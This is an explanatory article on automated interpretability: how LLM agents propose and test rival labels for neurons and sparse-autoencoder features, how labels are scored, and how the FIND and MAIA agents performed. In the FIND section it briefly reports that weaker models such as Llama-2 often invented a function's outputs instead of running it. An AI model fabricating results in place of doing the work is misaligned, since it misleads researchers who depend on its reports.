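# LLM agents that test rival explanations of a language model's internal components

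## What a component label is and how it is scored

Automated interpretability is a branch of AI research in which one language model describes the internal parts of another. A large language model (LLM) has far too many parts for people to inspect by hand, and the parts acquire their roles during training rather than from an engineer's design. Researchers therefore give a second LLM some evidence about a part and ask for a short English description, called a label. Since 2023, several groups have also built agents, which are LLMs that can run experiments through software tools. These agents propose competing labels for a part and test them against one another. The evidence on whether agents produce better labels than a single request is mixed, and much of it depends on how researchers score a label.

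### Components, activations and features

The target model is the model under study. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its layers compute long lists of numbers at each token. A component is any internal unit that a researcher wants to explain. The simplest is a neuron, which is a single entry in one of those lists. Neurons are in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one task. A component's activation is a number that measures how strongly it responds to a token or text.

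Neurons are hard to label because most of them are polysemantic, meaning they respond to two or more unrelated patterns. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to avoid this problem. An SAE is a small network that rewrites the target model's activations as a few active entries in a much longer list. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the computation. The SAE takes the activations x from one layer and computes f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where ReLU turns every negative number into zero. It then tries to rebuild x as x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. The SAE is trained to rebuild x accurately while keeping few entries active, so typically fewer than 1% of the entries in f are above zero for any one input. Each entry is called a feature and ideally responds to one concept. A typical SAE has between 16,384 and 262,144 features.

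Here is what the activations of one feature can look like over a fragment of text:

| and | he | was | over | the | moon | to | find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses this fragment to show an LLM how to read such evidence. Its other fragments contain "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". The sample answer, "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment," is a label. The word "the" has an activation of 6 in the fragment above only because of the words around it. A feature for idioms should stay at zero on the "the" in "the bus".

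### One request, one label

The method goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Researchers run a large body of text through the target model, find the texts on which a neuron's activation is highest, and show them to an LLM, whose description becomes the neuron's label. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a version still in common use, in which the LLM receives the top five texts as lists of tokens with their activations and completes the sentence "the main thing this neuron does is find". This produces a single-pass label, meaning that the LLM writes it in one step from fixed evidence and runs no further experiment.

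OpenAI reported that the vast majority of its 2023 explanations scored poorly, though more than 1,000 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

Paulo and colleagues applied the same method to SAE features at a larger scale. They recorded activations over 10 million tokens of web text and picked 40 activating texts, each 32 tokens long, for each feature. They then marked the activating tokens and prompted Llama 3.1 70B for one interpretation per feature. At their prices, this cost about $200 per million features. They released the code as a library, Delphi, which the LessWrong post *automating interpretability with agents 2* calls the current standard for labelling SAE features.

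Many of the labels are on Neuronpedia, a public website that has a page for each feature and lets users search over 50 million features and other directions inside models. A typical page, for a feature in Llama 3.1 8B, shows the label "technical descriptions of user interfaces and their functionalities", which GPT-4o-mini wrote using the OpenAI method.

The label an LLM writes depends heavily on the evidence it is shown. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a feature that the older method labelled "citation numbers", even when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the label. In the texts that activated the feature most strongly, the token right after the strongest activation was always "8". Once Neuronpedia listed those following tokens separately, the LLM labelled the same feature "say 8". A year later, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) still described many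 of the settings in such requests as "vibes-based". It also introduced a tool that translates activations directly into text, but warned that the tool can confabulate.

### Scoring an explanation

Bills and colleagues scored explanations by simulation. An LLM gets the explanation and a text, but not the real activations, and predicts an activation for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real values, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they are unrelated. Simulation takes a lot of compute, and Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that take less by treating the explanation as a yes-or-no classifier.

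In detection, a judge model receives the explanation and a shuffled batch of whole texts, and picks out the ones that should activate the component. In fuzzing, some tokens in the texts are highlighted, and the judge decides whether those are the activating tokens. For example, if the explanation is "words related to American football positions", a judge doing detection should accept a sentence about a Patriots tight end and reject one about the months in *The Lord of the Rings*. A judge doing fuzzing should accept the first sentence with "tight end" highlighted, and reject a sentence about line coaches with "about" and "men" highlighted.

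Detection is easy to compute by hand. Suppose a feature activates on "stop" when "don't" or "won't" comes just before it, and its label is "encouragement not to stop". EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, uses this activation pattern to explain scoring errors. The ten texts below are invented.

| Text | Feature active? | Judge's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Don't stop now, we are nearly there | yes | yes |
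| Please don't stop the music | yes | yes |
| Whatever they say, don't stop writing | yes | yes |
| The rain won't stop before Monday | yes | no |
| My phone won't stop ringing | yes | no |
| Never stop asking questions | no | yes |
| The bus leaves at nine | no | no |
| Add two cups of flour | no | no |
| Shares fell by three per cent | no | no |
| Her brother plays the cello | no | no |

The judge answered yes four times and was right three times, so precision is 3/4 = 0.75. The feature was active on five texts and the judge found three of them, so recall is 3/5 = 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

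F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

Delphi reports F1 by default. Paulo and colleagues report accuracy, which would be 7/10 for this table. Other groups use the area under a curve. A detection score of 0.7 in one paper is therefore not necessarily comparable with 0.7 in another.

In the remaining test, an LLM writes new texts from the explanation alone, and the researcher feeds them to the target model. Generative accuracy is the share of these texts that activate the component. If the label for the feature above were "the word stop", the LLM might write "the bus will stop here", which would not activate the feature, and the score would drop. If the label were "stop after don't", every new text would activate the feature and the score would be perfect, although the label misses "won't". Boggust and colleagues find that generation scores are lower for labels that are too broad, while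 detection-type scores are lower for labels that are too narrow. A label that does well on only one of them may therefore still be badly wrong.

All of these scores concern what activates a component, but some features are easier to describe by their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the target model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the input. Testing a label that describes an effect on the output requires steering, which means raising or lowering the feature's activation while the target model generates text and observing how the text changes.

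Explanation scores agree with human judgment to some degree. When people rated how well explanations fitted particular texts, Paulo and colleagues found that the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. But the methods can give very different scores for the same feature. An explanation about verbs that link a subject to further information scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, because it identified the right tokens but was very vague about their contexts.

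van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how stable the scores are. They rescored roughly 250 features per experiment while changing one thing at a time, and computed the share of the variation that came from lasting differences between features (1 would be perfect reliability). For detection on the small model Pythia-160M the share was 0.82 when only the wording of the explanation changed. It was 0.18 when they drew a fresh random sample of activating texts and 0.15 when they changed the source of the texts. Fuzzing never got above 0.35 under any change, on either of their two models. Average detection scores, meanwhile, barely moved between text sources. So an average over hundreds of features can look solid while the score of any one feature is mostly luck of the draw, and a comparison between two labels for the same feature is much safer if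 both face the same texts.

Another worry is what Kim and colleagues call a self-referential loop, in which an LLM writes the explanation and an LLM scores it. They point out that agents that run their own experiments have the same problem if an LLM still makes the final judgement.

### Why the top texts mislead

Top-activating texts show only a component's strongest responses, so labels based on them can be too narrow. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, an LLM shown a feature's top texts described it as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When shown texts from the whole range of activations, the LLM added the colloquial "buff" and the television character Buffy. The narrow label scored 0.74 on detection and the wider one 0.93. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports average precision of 0.85 but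 average recall of only 0.64 for labels made from top texts and tested on weaker ones too.

Sampling texts from the whole activation range gives better labels on average than using only the top texts, but it replaces one kind of mistake with another. For a feature about food, the LLM wrote a clear label from the top texts, with a detection score of 0.89. When it was given texts from the whole range, it wrote a confused label about prepositions and possession that scored 0.54.

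A second problem is that top texts contain no near misses, so they don't show where the component stops responding. Standard scoring does little to fix this, because the inactive texts are usually a random sample. In the table above, "Never stop asking questions" is the only inactive text that resembles the active ones, and a random sample would almost never include it. Without it, the same label would have a precision of 1, and its F1 would rise to 0.75.

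Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that OpenAI's simulation score can miss large errors in a label. The score used ten texts per neuron, five with top activations and five random. If a neuron activates only on "2000" and its label is "years 2000 and 2001", half of what the label covers is wrong. But if one text in a thousand contains "2001", the five random texts have only about a 0.5% chance of exposing the error. Huang and colleagues then took 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8, had GPT-3.5 write texts to fit each explanation, and searched a large corpus for texts that activated the neuron without fitting the explanation. Precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Among these explanations, which were OpenAI's best-scoring, a higher simulation score did not go with a higher F1 (the correlation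 was −0.1).

Delphi's documentation, *Automated Interpretability*, describes an optional setting that finds inactive texts close in meaning to the active ones and shows them to the LLM that writes the label. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each label twice, once against random inactive texts and once against texts on which a similar feature activates.

Several descriptions can also fit the same top texts equally well, and adding more texts of the same kind won't show which is right. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early language model. Annotators looked for a common pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a given coordinate of the model. They found one in 80% of cases, compared with 82% for random directions, which there is no reason to think the model uses, and 14%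 for randomly chosen sentences. The samples were small (25 coordinates and 33 directions), but the similar rates for coordinates and random directions suggest that a convincing pattern in the top texts is hardly evidence that the component represents that pattern. Annotators also gave one coordinate three confident but incompatible descriptions, each based on a different collection of text.

Feature sensitivity is how reliably a feature activates on texts similar to those that already activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) took 15 activating texts for each feature, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. They used no labels, so a bad label could not have caused a miss. Among 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 activated on half or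 fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

Tian and colleagues checked whether the new texts were poor imitations by showing them to human annotators who did not know which texts were which. The annotators rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% of those that activated it, so the failures came from the features, not from poor imitation. A feature whose top texts are all about harmful requests may ignore many other harmful requests, and its label does not show this. Most features did well, and only 82 of 1,347 (about 6%) did poorly. But the study left out rare features and those that need long contexts, and average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. When Tian and colleagues added automatic labels to the instructions for GPT-4.1-mini,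 fewer of the new texts activated the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

### From a label to a loop

The obvious remedy is to write new texts and measure the component's activations on them. In a simple version from OpenAI in 2023, GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to its own explanation, then revised the explanation based on the neuron's activations on them, and scores went up. OpenAI's stated goal was for models to "form, test, and iterate on fully general hypotheses" as a human researcher would. Later agents differ in many details but share a five-step loop, which the "stop" feature can illustrate.

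1. **Observe.** The agent collects texts that activate the component. Say that all of them contain "don't stop".
2. **Propose rivals.** It writes several hypotheses, each of which predicts what will activate the component or what changing it will do. Here they might be the word "stop", "stop" after a negated verb, and encouragement to carry on.
3. **Design prompts.** It writes texts on which the hypotheses disagree. Some are negative controls, which a hypothesis predicts will leave the component inactive. The most useful of these are boundary prompts, which lie close to the texts that do activate it. "The rain won't stop" should activate the feature under the first two hypotheses but not the third.
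4. **Measure.** Software runs the prompts through the target model and records the real activations. No judge model is involved at this point.
5. **Revise or stop.** The agent drops or rewrites the hypotheses that predicted wrongly and goes back to designing prompts. It stops when one hypothesis fits the measurements well enough, or when the budget runs out.

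## How a controlled prompt separates rival explanations

An agent learns which hypothesis is right only from prompts on which its hypotheses disagree. A constructed example shows why. Suppose an SAE feature activates on these three invented texts:

- She paid the cheque in at the bank
- The bank raised its mortgage rates in May
- He owes the bank four thousand pounds

Suppose a feature responds to the word "bank" in financial text. At least three hypotheses fit this observation. The word hypothesis is that the feature responds to "bank" wherever it occurs. The topic hypothesis is that it responds to financial text, with or without the word. The combined hypothesis is that it responds to "bank" only in financial text.

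### Four kinds of prompt

The hypotheses involve the word and the topic, which can vary separately, so there are four kinds of prompt. Each cell below has an example and the three predictions.

| | Financial topic | Other topic |
|---|---|---|
| **"bank" present** | "The bank raised its rates." Word: active. Topic: active. Combined: active. | "The otter slept on the river bank." Word: active. Topic: inactive. Combined: inactive. |
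| **"bank" absent** | "The company issued new shares." Word: inactive. Topic: active. Combined: inactive. | "Add two cups of flour." Word: inactive. Topic: inactive. Combined: inactive. |

All the top-activating texts came from the upper left cell, where the hypotheses agree. If an agent wrote fifty more sentences about banks and mortgages and all of them activated the feature, it still couldn't tell which hypothesis was right. The flour sentence doesn't help choose between the three either. Prompts like these can still catch a mistake that all the hypotheses share. For instance, some SAE features are active on a large share of all text, and if the flour sentence activated this one, that would be evidence against all three hypotheses.

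The otter and the shares are the informative prompts.

### What one result is worth

Take only the word and topic hypotheses, and give them even odds. Prompts are imperfect, and an activation can land just on the wrong side of a cut-off, so suppose that even the true hypothesis predicts wrongly 10% of the time. The agent runs the otter sentence and the feature activates. The word hypothesis gave this result a probability of 0.9 and the topic hypothesis gave it 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the word hypothesis is now

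0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If a second prompt of this kind also activates the feature, the probability becomes

0.9 × 0.9 / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.99 (to two decimals)

If the feature is inactive on the second prompt, the two results cancel and the odds are even again. Under both hypotheses, a sentence about mortgages at the bank has a 0.9 probability of activating the feature, so an active result leaves the probability of each hypothesis at its starting value of 0.5.

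A test's value can also be measured by how many bits of uncertainty it removes, which is zero for the mortgage sentence. Two equally likely hypotheses leave 1 bit of uncertainty. If the first test raises the probability of one to 0.9, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits, so the test removes about 0.53 bits. A second test removes about 0.21 bits on average, because the answer is already fairly clear.

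All of this assumes that the errors are independent, so it is better to use two quite different sentences. If "The otter slept on the river bank" goes wrong, "The otter sat on the river bank" probably will too, so the second sentence adds almost nothing to the first.

With the combined hypothesis included again, all three hypotheses start at a probability of one third. If the otter sentence leaves the feature inactive, the word hypothesis drops to 0.05, and the topic and combined hypotheses rise to 0.47 each. More sentences about river banks won't separate these two, because both predict an inactive feature every time. To separate them, the agent has to run the sentence about shares. If that also leaves the feature inactive, the combined hypothesis rises to 0.82 and the others have 0.09 each.

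If both sentences activate the feature, the same calculation gives the word hypothesis and the topic hypothesis a probability of 0.47 each, although each made a wrong prediction. This happens because Bayes' rule only divides the probability among the hypotheses on the list. A person would notice that none of them fits and that the feature may be polysemantic, responding separately to the word and to the topic, but an agent that only ranks its list would miss this.

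Real features raise the same problem. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to write explanations, describes a feature that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, a pattern of the combined kind. A baseline method had labelled it as third-person singular verbs, but texts written to fit that label did not activate it. Neuronpedia labelled another feature as web development instructions, but texts written from that label produced zero activation because the feature was specific to the programming language Dart. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) filters out poor features with a judge model, which is told that similar sentence topics "are NOT enough". Some agents, such as *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), work through several candidate explanations for one feature at once.

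### Matched pairs

Two sentences from different cells usually differ in more than the word or the topic. For example, "Interest rates rose again in March and the bank passed the increase on to its borrowers" and "A heron stood on the bank" differ in topic, but also in length, style and the position of "bank". If only the long sentence activates the feature, the topic may not be the reason. A matched pair rules out most of the alternatives by changing only one element.

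| Element changed | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The borrower waited by the bank | The otter waited by the bank |
| Word | She got the loan from her bank | She got the loan from her lender |

The word hypothesis predicts that swapping the borrower for the otter leaves the activation unchanged, while the other two predict a fall. If the borrower is swapped for the loan instead, the topic hypothesis predicts no change and the other two predict a fall.

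The words that set the topic also need to come before the word being measured, because most LLMs pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones. "The bank was insolvent" and "The bank was steep" are identical up to "bank", so an agent that used this pair would measure identical activations on that word. It might conclude that the topic is irrelevant, when the text up to that point contained no information about the topic.

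Even a careful pair should be checked for differences in length and position. Researchers often define a text's activation as the highest value on any of its tokens, so longer texts are more likely to pass a cut-off by chance. With a 1% chance per token, a ten-token text would pass about 10% of the time and a 64-token text about 47%. Position matters because the first token of a text often has abnormal activations, and some features encode position itself. Keeping "bank" in the same place in both versions controls for position, as long as the words before it split into the same number of tokens.

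Changing the prompt's language helps separate meaning from spelling. If the feature responds to finance as a topic, a French sentence about a company issuing shares should activate it. If it doesn't, "finance" is too broad a description and "English financial vocabulary" may be closer. A German sentence about a park bench provides the opposite test, because it can use the word "Bank" without any financial meaning.

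### Boundary prompts

The flour sentence is a poor negative control because almost any hypothesis about banks would pass it. Boundary prompts are much harder to pass. For the combined hypothesis, they include "the blood bank needs donors" and "a bank of screens", which keep the word but change the topic, and "the building society approved the loan", which keeps the topic but drops the word. Whether a prompt is a negative control depends on the hypothesis. The building society sentence should leave the feature inactive if the combined hypothesis is right, but activate it if the topic hypothesis is right. One agent, DAFI, has a formula for how reliably a component stays inactive on negative controls.

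An LLM can write boundary prompts, but a researcher can also look for them in existing text, as Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) do in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. They argue that automatic explanations ignore polysemanticity and tend to be too broad. To expose the overly broad ones, they use similarity to find "close negative" sentences, which resemble the texts that activate a feature but do not activate it themselves.

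The choice of negatives can greatly change the measured precision of the same label, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the bank feature follows the combined hypothesis, but its label is just "finance". A judge model gets 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 that don't, and applies the label perfectly. If the inactive texts are a random sample, perhaps one is about finance. The judge accepts it, which adds one false positive, and precision is 50/51 = 0.98. If the inactive texts are close negatives and half of them are about loans and shares, there are 25 false positives, and precision is 50/75 = 0.67. Recall is 1 in both cases.

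Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi report that their similarity-based evaluation exposes biases in existing interpretability methods, as one would expect from this arithmetic. They also use a structured format that divides an explanation into separate parts, which suits a polysemantic feature because unrelated patterns no longer have to fit into one phrase. A tree-based procedure then refines the explanation over several rounds. They find that the format and the procedure both improve explanation quality.

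Close negatives can mislead because some features activate unreliably. Tian and colleagues found features that stay inactive on many texts that are nearly indistinguishable from those that activate them. A close negative for such a feature may be a text that fits the label but didn't activate the feature, in which case narrowing the label to exclude it would be a mistake. Using several different prompts in each cell helps distinguish an unreliable feature from a wrong label.

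### Prompts written to break an explanation

Once an agent favours one explanation, the most useful prompts are those most likely to prove it wrong. The agent can look for a text that fits the explanation but doesn't activate the component, or one that activates the component but doesn't fit the explanation.

Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's neuron labels by reading each one as a claim that the neuron activates on "all and only" the texts that the label describes. The errors they found were often strange. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence, stayed inactive on "Thursday" in another, and activated on "Philadelphia". Because a bad test sentence can make a good label look wrong, the researchers also checked the test sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

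Huang and colleagues also tested whether labels help find the neurons that affect the model's output. Given "The year after 2023 is", the target model should continue with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, giving it the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They made such swaps in groups of neurons chosen by their labels. On most tasks, the swaps worked about as often as with neurons picked at random. They worked far more often with neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant tokens. So a label can describe some of the texts that activate a neuron without helping to find the neurons that affect the output.

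The largest use of breaking tests so far has been on features for reasoning. Several studies had compared texts with and without step-by-step reasoning, and called the features that differed most "reasoning features". But reasoning texts also contain many words like "wait" and "let", so, as in the bank example, a feature that responds only to those words would show the same difference. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the two missing cases, which were texts with these words but no reasoning and texts with reasoning but without these words.

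One study took the 100 features with the biggest differences in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. To put cue words into text that contained no reasoning, it inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into ordinary web text, then compared the feature's activations on the matched pair of altered and unaltered texts. It measured the change with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and counted a feature as sensitive to tokens if d was at least 0.2 and the change was statistically significant. Between 45% and 90% of the features met both criteria.

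That range is generous because it counts effects as small as a d of 0.2 and uses each feature's strongest result from several ways of inserting tokens, including single words, short phrases and words with their usual context. With the stricter cut-off of 0.8, between 23% and 66% of the features qualify in the main results. Inserting a few words is still enough to produce a large change in many features that earlier methods would have labelled as reasoning.

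For the features that passed, Gemini 3 Pro proposed a hypothesis about what each one responded to and wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- **Pattern without reasoning.** Text that contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning counted if it activated the feature to more than half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts.
- **Reasoning without the pattern.** A paraphrase of an activating text that kept the reasoning but changed the wording counted if the activation was below 5% of that maximum.

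The model had up to ten rounds and could stop early once it had three of each. None of the 248 features tested this way met the standard for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

I would not read this as 248 useless features, and neither should anyone choosing between labels.

A search for counterexamples can show that they exist, but it doesn't measure how often they occur in ordinary text. A feature could track reasoning in most natural texts and still fail under ten rounds of deliberate attack. Gemini also made the final classification, although it was based on measured activations. Ma, Liang and colleagues note that reasoning may be spread over many features, which tests of single features cannot rule out. But the result does refute the strong claim that any of these features responds to reasoning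 regardless of wording.

### Explanations that nothing could break

Some explanations pass these tests only because they are vague. Huang and colleagues give the example "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". This label fits whether or not a question mark activates the neuron, because the first half covers all sentence-ending punctuation and the second half covers only periods. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", which is vague in the same way. For a feature "related to banks", it's unclear whether the building society is a negative control.

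*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the philosophy of science to describe what makes one explanation of a neural network better than another. It argues that any valid explanation must be falsifiable, meaning that it makes testable predictions, and it favors explanations that make risky predictions and rule out more of the possible results. The combined hypothesis is riskier than "related to banks" because a single reliable response to the building society would count against it.

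Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be hard to vary, meaning that no small edit improves their score. The score is the logarithm of the probability an explanation gives to the observed data, minus a measure of its complexity. Suppose an agent thinks a component responds to the word "bank". After each failed test, the agent can keep this explanation by adding an exception, first for river banks, then for blood banks, then for banks of screens. Each exception improves the fit to the data but adds complexity. "Bank in financial text" covers all three exceptions in four words, and also predicts the component's response to uses of "bank" that the agent has not tried yet.

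### Fresh prompts for the final score

An agent that revises an explanation until it fits a set of prompts cannot use those prompts to show that the explanation is good. Suppose an agent has ten prompts and tries 20 explanations that predict results no better than a coin flip. Each has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right. If their guesses are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 68%. The agent would then keep the best one and report at least 80% accuracy, although that explanation would get only five right on average on ten new prompts.

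Real revisions are better than coin flips, but the bias has the same direction and grows with the number of revisions. This matters for any comparison with single-pass labels, which have had no chance to adapt to the test prompts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish how well an explanation fits the data available when it was written from how well it does on later data, which they compare to a held-out test set in machine learning. They add that the later data can be more of the same kind or come from a deliberate search for observations that would refute the explanation.

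A good final test combines prompts written from the finished explanation with prompts taken from ordinary text that activates the component, because the first kind misses whatever the explanation omits. The test should use the same prompts for every competing explanation.

An agent that checks its results after every prompt and stops as soon as they look convincing will sometimes mistake chance for a real effect. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* proposes a method that lets researchers stop at any point without raising the rate of false positives. The method compares the target model's behaviour with and without a feature, and after each comparison updates a running measure of evidence called an e-process.

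In the bank example, the agent can keep a running total, a simple e-process, that starts at 1. It multiplies the total by 9 whenever a discriminating prompt favours the word hypothesis and divides it by 9 whenever the prompt favours the topic hypothesis. If the topic hypothesis is true and the 10% error rate is right, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1, so the total has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however many times the agent checks it.

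## FIND and MAIA: the first agents that ran their own experiments

OpenAI's revision step in 2023 let GPT-4 test an explanation it had already written. Later that year, in *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had GPT-4 run the whole investigation. The model chose every input, read every output and decided when to stop. Nobody knows the correct explanation of a real neuron, so the researchers tested the agent on functions they had written themselves.

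### Functions with known answers

FIND has 1,000 functions that take numbers, 1,000 that take strings of letters and 275 that take words or names. The agent can run a function but can't read its code.

The word functions are the closest to components of a language model. Many of them imitate a neuron that responds to one concept, such as road transport. Behind the scenes, an LLM called Vicuna-13B reads the input word and answers 1 if it is related to the concept and 0 if it isn't. The function returns

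s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers. The average output was 0.85 on words that people had listed for a concept and 0.08 on words from other concepts' lists, so the functions mostly work as intended. Sixty of them respond to either of two concepts, like a polysemantic neuron. Others map one fact to another, such as a country to its capital, sometimes with a hidden exception (for countries in Asia, say, the function returns "undefined").

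GPT-4 investigated the road transport function in four rounds. These are most of the words it tried:

| Round | High | In between | Near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | car 0.98 | | cat, dog, fish, tree, house |
| 2 | | bicycle 0.41 | airplane, love, hate, happiness |
| 3 | bus 0.98 | train 0.13 | boat, walking, swimming, lion |
| 4 | motorcycle 0.95 | scooter 0.54 | helicopter, submarine |

The agent found no pattern in the first round, suspected transport after the second, and suspected ground transport after the third. It then tested vehicles for air, water and space, and concluded that the function was selective for "ground transportation vehicles". That is close but too broad, because "train" had scored only 0.13. The agent had tested this example of ground transport that is not road transport, but its conclusion did not account for the result.

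GPT-4 made a similar mistake with a numeric function that stays at 9.7, falls steeply around x = 5.7 and then stays at 0.7. It queried every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at x = 5 and 1.23 at x = 7, but its description put the fall between −6 and 0. In both cases the agent already had the measurements it needed, so more experiments would not have fixed the description.

### How the descriptions scored

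For numeric functions, the agent also had to write code g that reproduced the function f. The code passed if its normalized error, E[(f − g)²] / E[f²], was below 0.1 for inputs between −128 and 128. GPT-4's code passed for 33% of the numeric functions and 23% of the string functions, for which the outputs had to match exactly.

For word functions, a judge model read the agent's description and picked which of three inputs matched it, ten times per function. For a function about Greek mythology, the choice might be between "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU". Guessing would score 0.33. Schwettmann and colleagues compared the agent with GPT-4 writing a description in a single pass from ten fixed examples, and with an agent that received the same ten examples before starting its own experiments.

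| GPT-4's score | Agent alone | Single pass | Agent with the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Factual relations | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

By the researchers' count, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It also did much worse than the single pass on concepts, but the single pass had the advantage of ten examples chosen by people, two of which were always related to the function. The agent had to find a related word by itself, and it tended to start with words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function for arachnids or *The New York Times*. Later agents avoid this problem by starting from texts that activate the component.

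The last two columns are the fairer test, because both methods had the same examples. Experiments didn't improve scores on concepts but helped a good deal on relations, perhaps because ten examples can easily miss a hidden exception. The scoring may also partly explain the tie on concepts. The wrong options came at random from other functions, so "ground transportation" would almost always pass as a description of road transport.

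Weaker models made poor agents. Llama-2 averaged 1.4 rounds of queries per function, compared with 4.1 for GPT-4, and often made up the function's outputs instead of running it.

Schwettmann and colleagues describe FIND as a test of skills that are necessary but not sufficient. They planned to add parts of real circuits to it. HyVE later checked explanations against transformer circuits with known roles.

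### MAIA's tools, and one neuron

The same group then moved to real neurons in vision models. MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) introduced MAIA, an agent built on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. (CSAIL is MIT's computer science and AI laboratory.) MAIA writes short Python programs that call a few tools:

- One tool finds the 15 photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, that activate the neuron most, and darkens everything outside the activating region.
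- An image generator, Stable Diffusion, makes new pictures from MAIA's text prompts.
- An image editor, InstructPix2Pix, changes one thing in a picture, for example by replacing a dog with a lion.
- A fresh copy of GPT-4V, which knows nothing of MAIA's hypotheses, describes what a set of pictures has in common.

MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes how MAIA investigated one neuron. The photographs that activated the neuron most showed people in formal dress, with close-ups of their chins and necks. MAIA proposed that the neuron responded to facial expressions, chins or neckties. It couldn't tell which from the photographs, because the people wearing ties also had chins and facial expressions. So MAIA had an image editor add a bow tie to a picture of a face, and the neuron's response rose. The chin was there before and after the edit, so it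 can't explain the rise, and neither can the expression if the editor left it unchanged.

That suggests a final description like "ties and bow ties", which is slightly broader than MAIA's third guess. A careful agent would still test a scarf or a necklace, in case the neuron responds to anything worn at the neck, and a bow tie with no person in the picture. MAIA can run such tests, and in one it compared a bow tie on a pet with one on a child. Once it is confident, it writes a long description and a short label, joining the concepts with "OR" if the neuron seems to respond to several.

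### MAIA against captions and people

The main single-pass method compared with MAIA was MILAN, an earlier captioning model from the same laboratory. MIT CSAIL's *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* explains that MILAN describes the image regions that activate a neuron most. The comparison covered 100 neurons from each of three vision models. Eight human specialists also labelled a quarter of these neurons using MAIA's tools. They typically ran about seven experiments per neuron, though one neuron took 39.

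The most convincing comparison used human readers. Each reader saw a description and four sets of real photographs, and had to pick the set that strongly activated the neuron. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Vision model | MILAN | MAIA | Human specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66% | 79% | 85% |
| CLIP | 57% | 65% | 70% |
| DINO | 48% | 67% | 81% |

On all three models, MAIA's descriptions were more useful than MILAN's but less useful than the specialists'. The comparison covered only 25 neurons per model.

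CLIP-Dissect, which matches neurons to concepts from a list and runs no new experiments, was a stronger rival than MILAN on two of the three models. The researchers also generated images to fit each method's description of a neuron and measured how strongly the images activated it. On ResNet-152, the average activation was 3.50 for MAIA, 3.37 for CLIP-Dissect and 2.99 for MILAN. On CLIP, the figures were 3.41, 3.36 and 2.79. MAIA beat both by a wide margin only on DINO, with 1.93 against 0.44 for CLIP-Dissect and 1.03 for MILAN. So on ResNet-152 and CLIP, much of MAIA's apparent advantage came from comparing it with MILAN rather than CLIP-Dissect.

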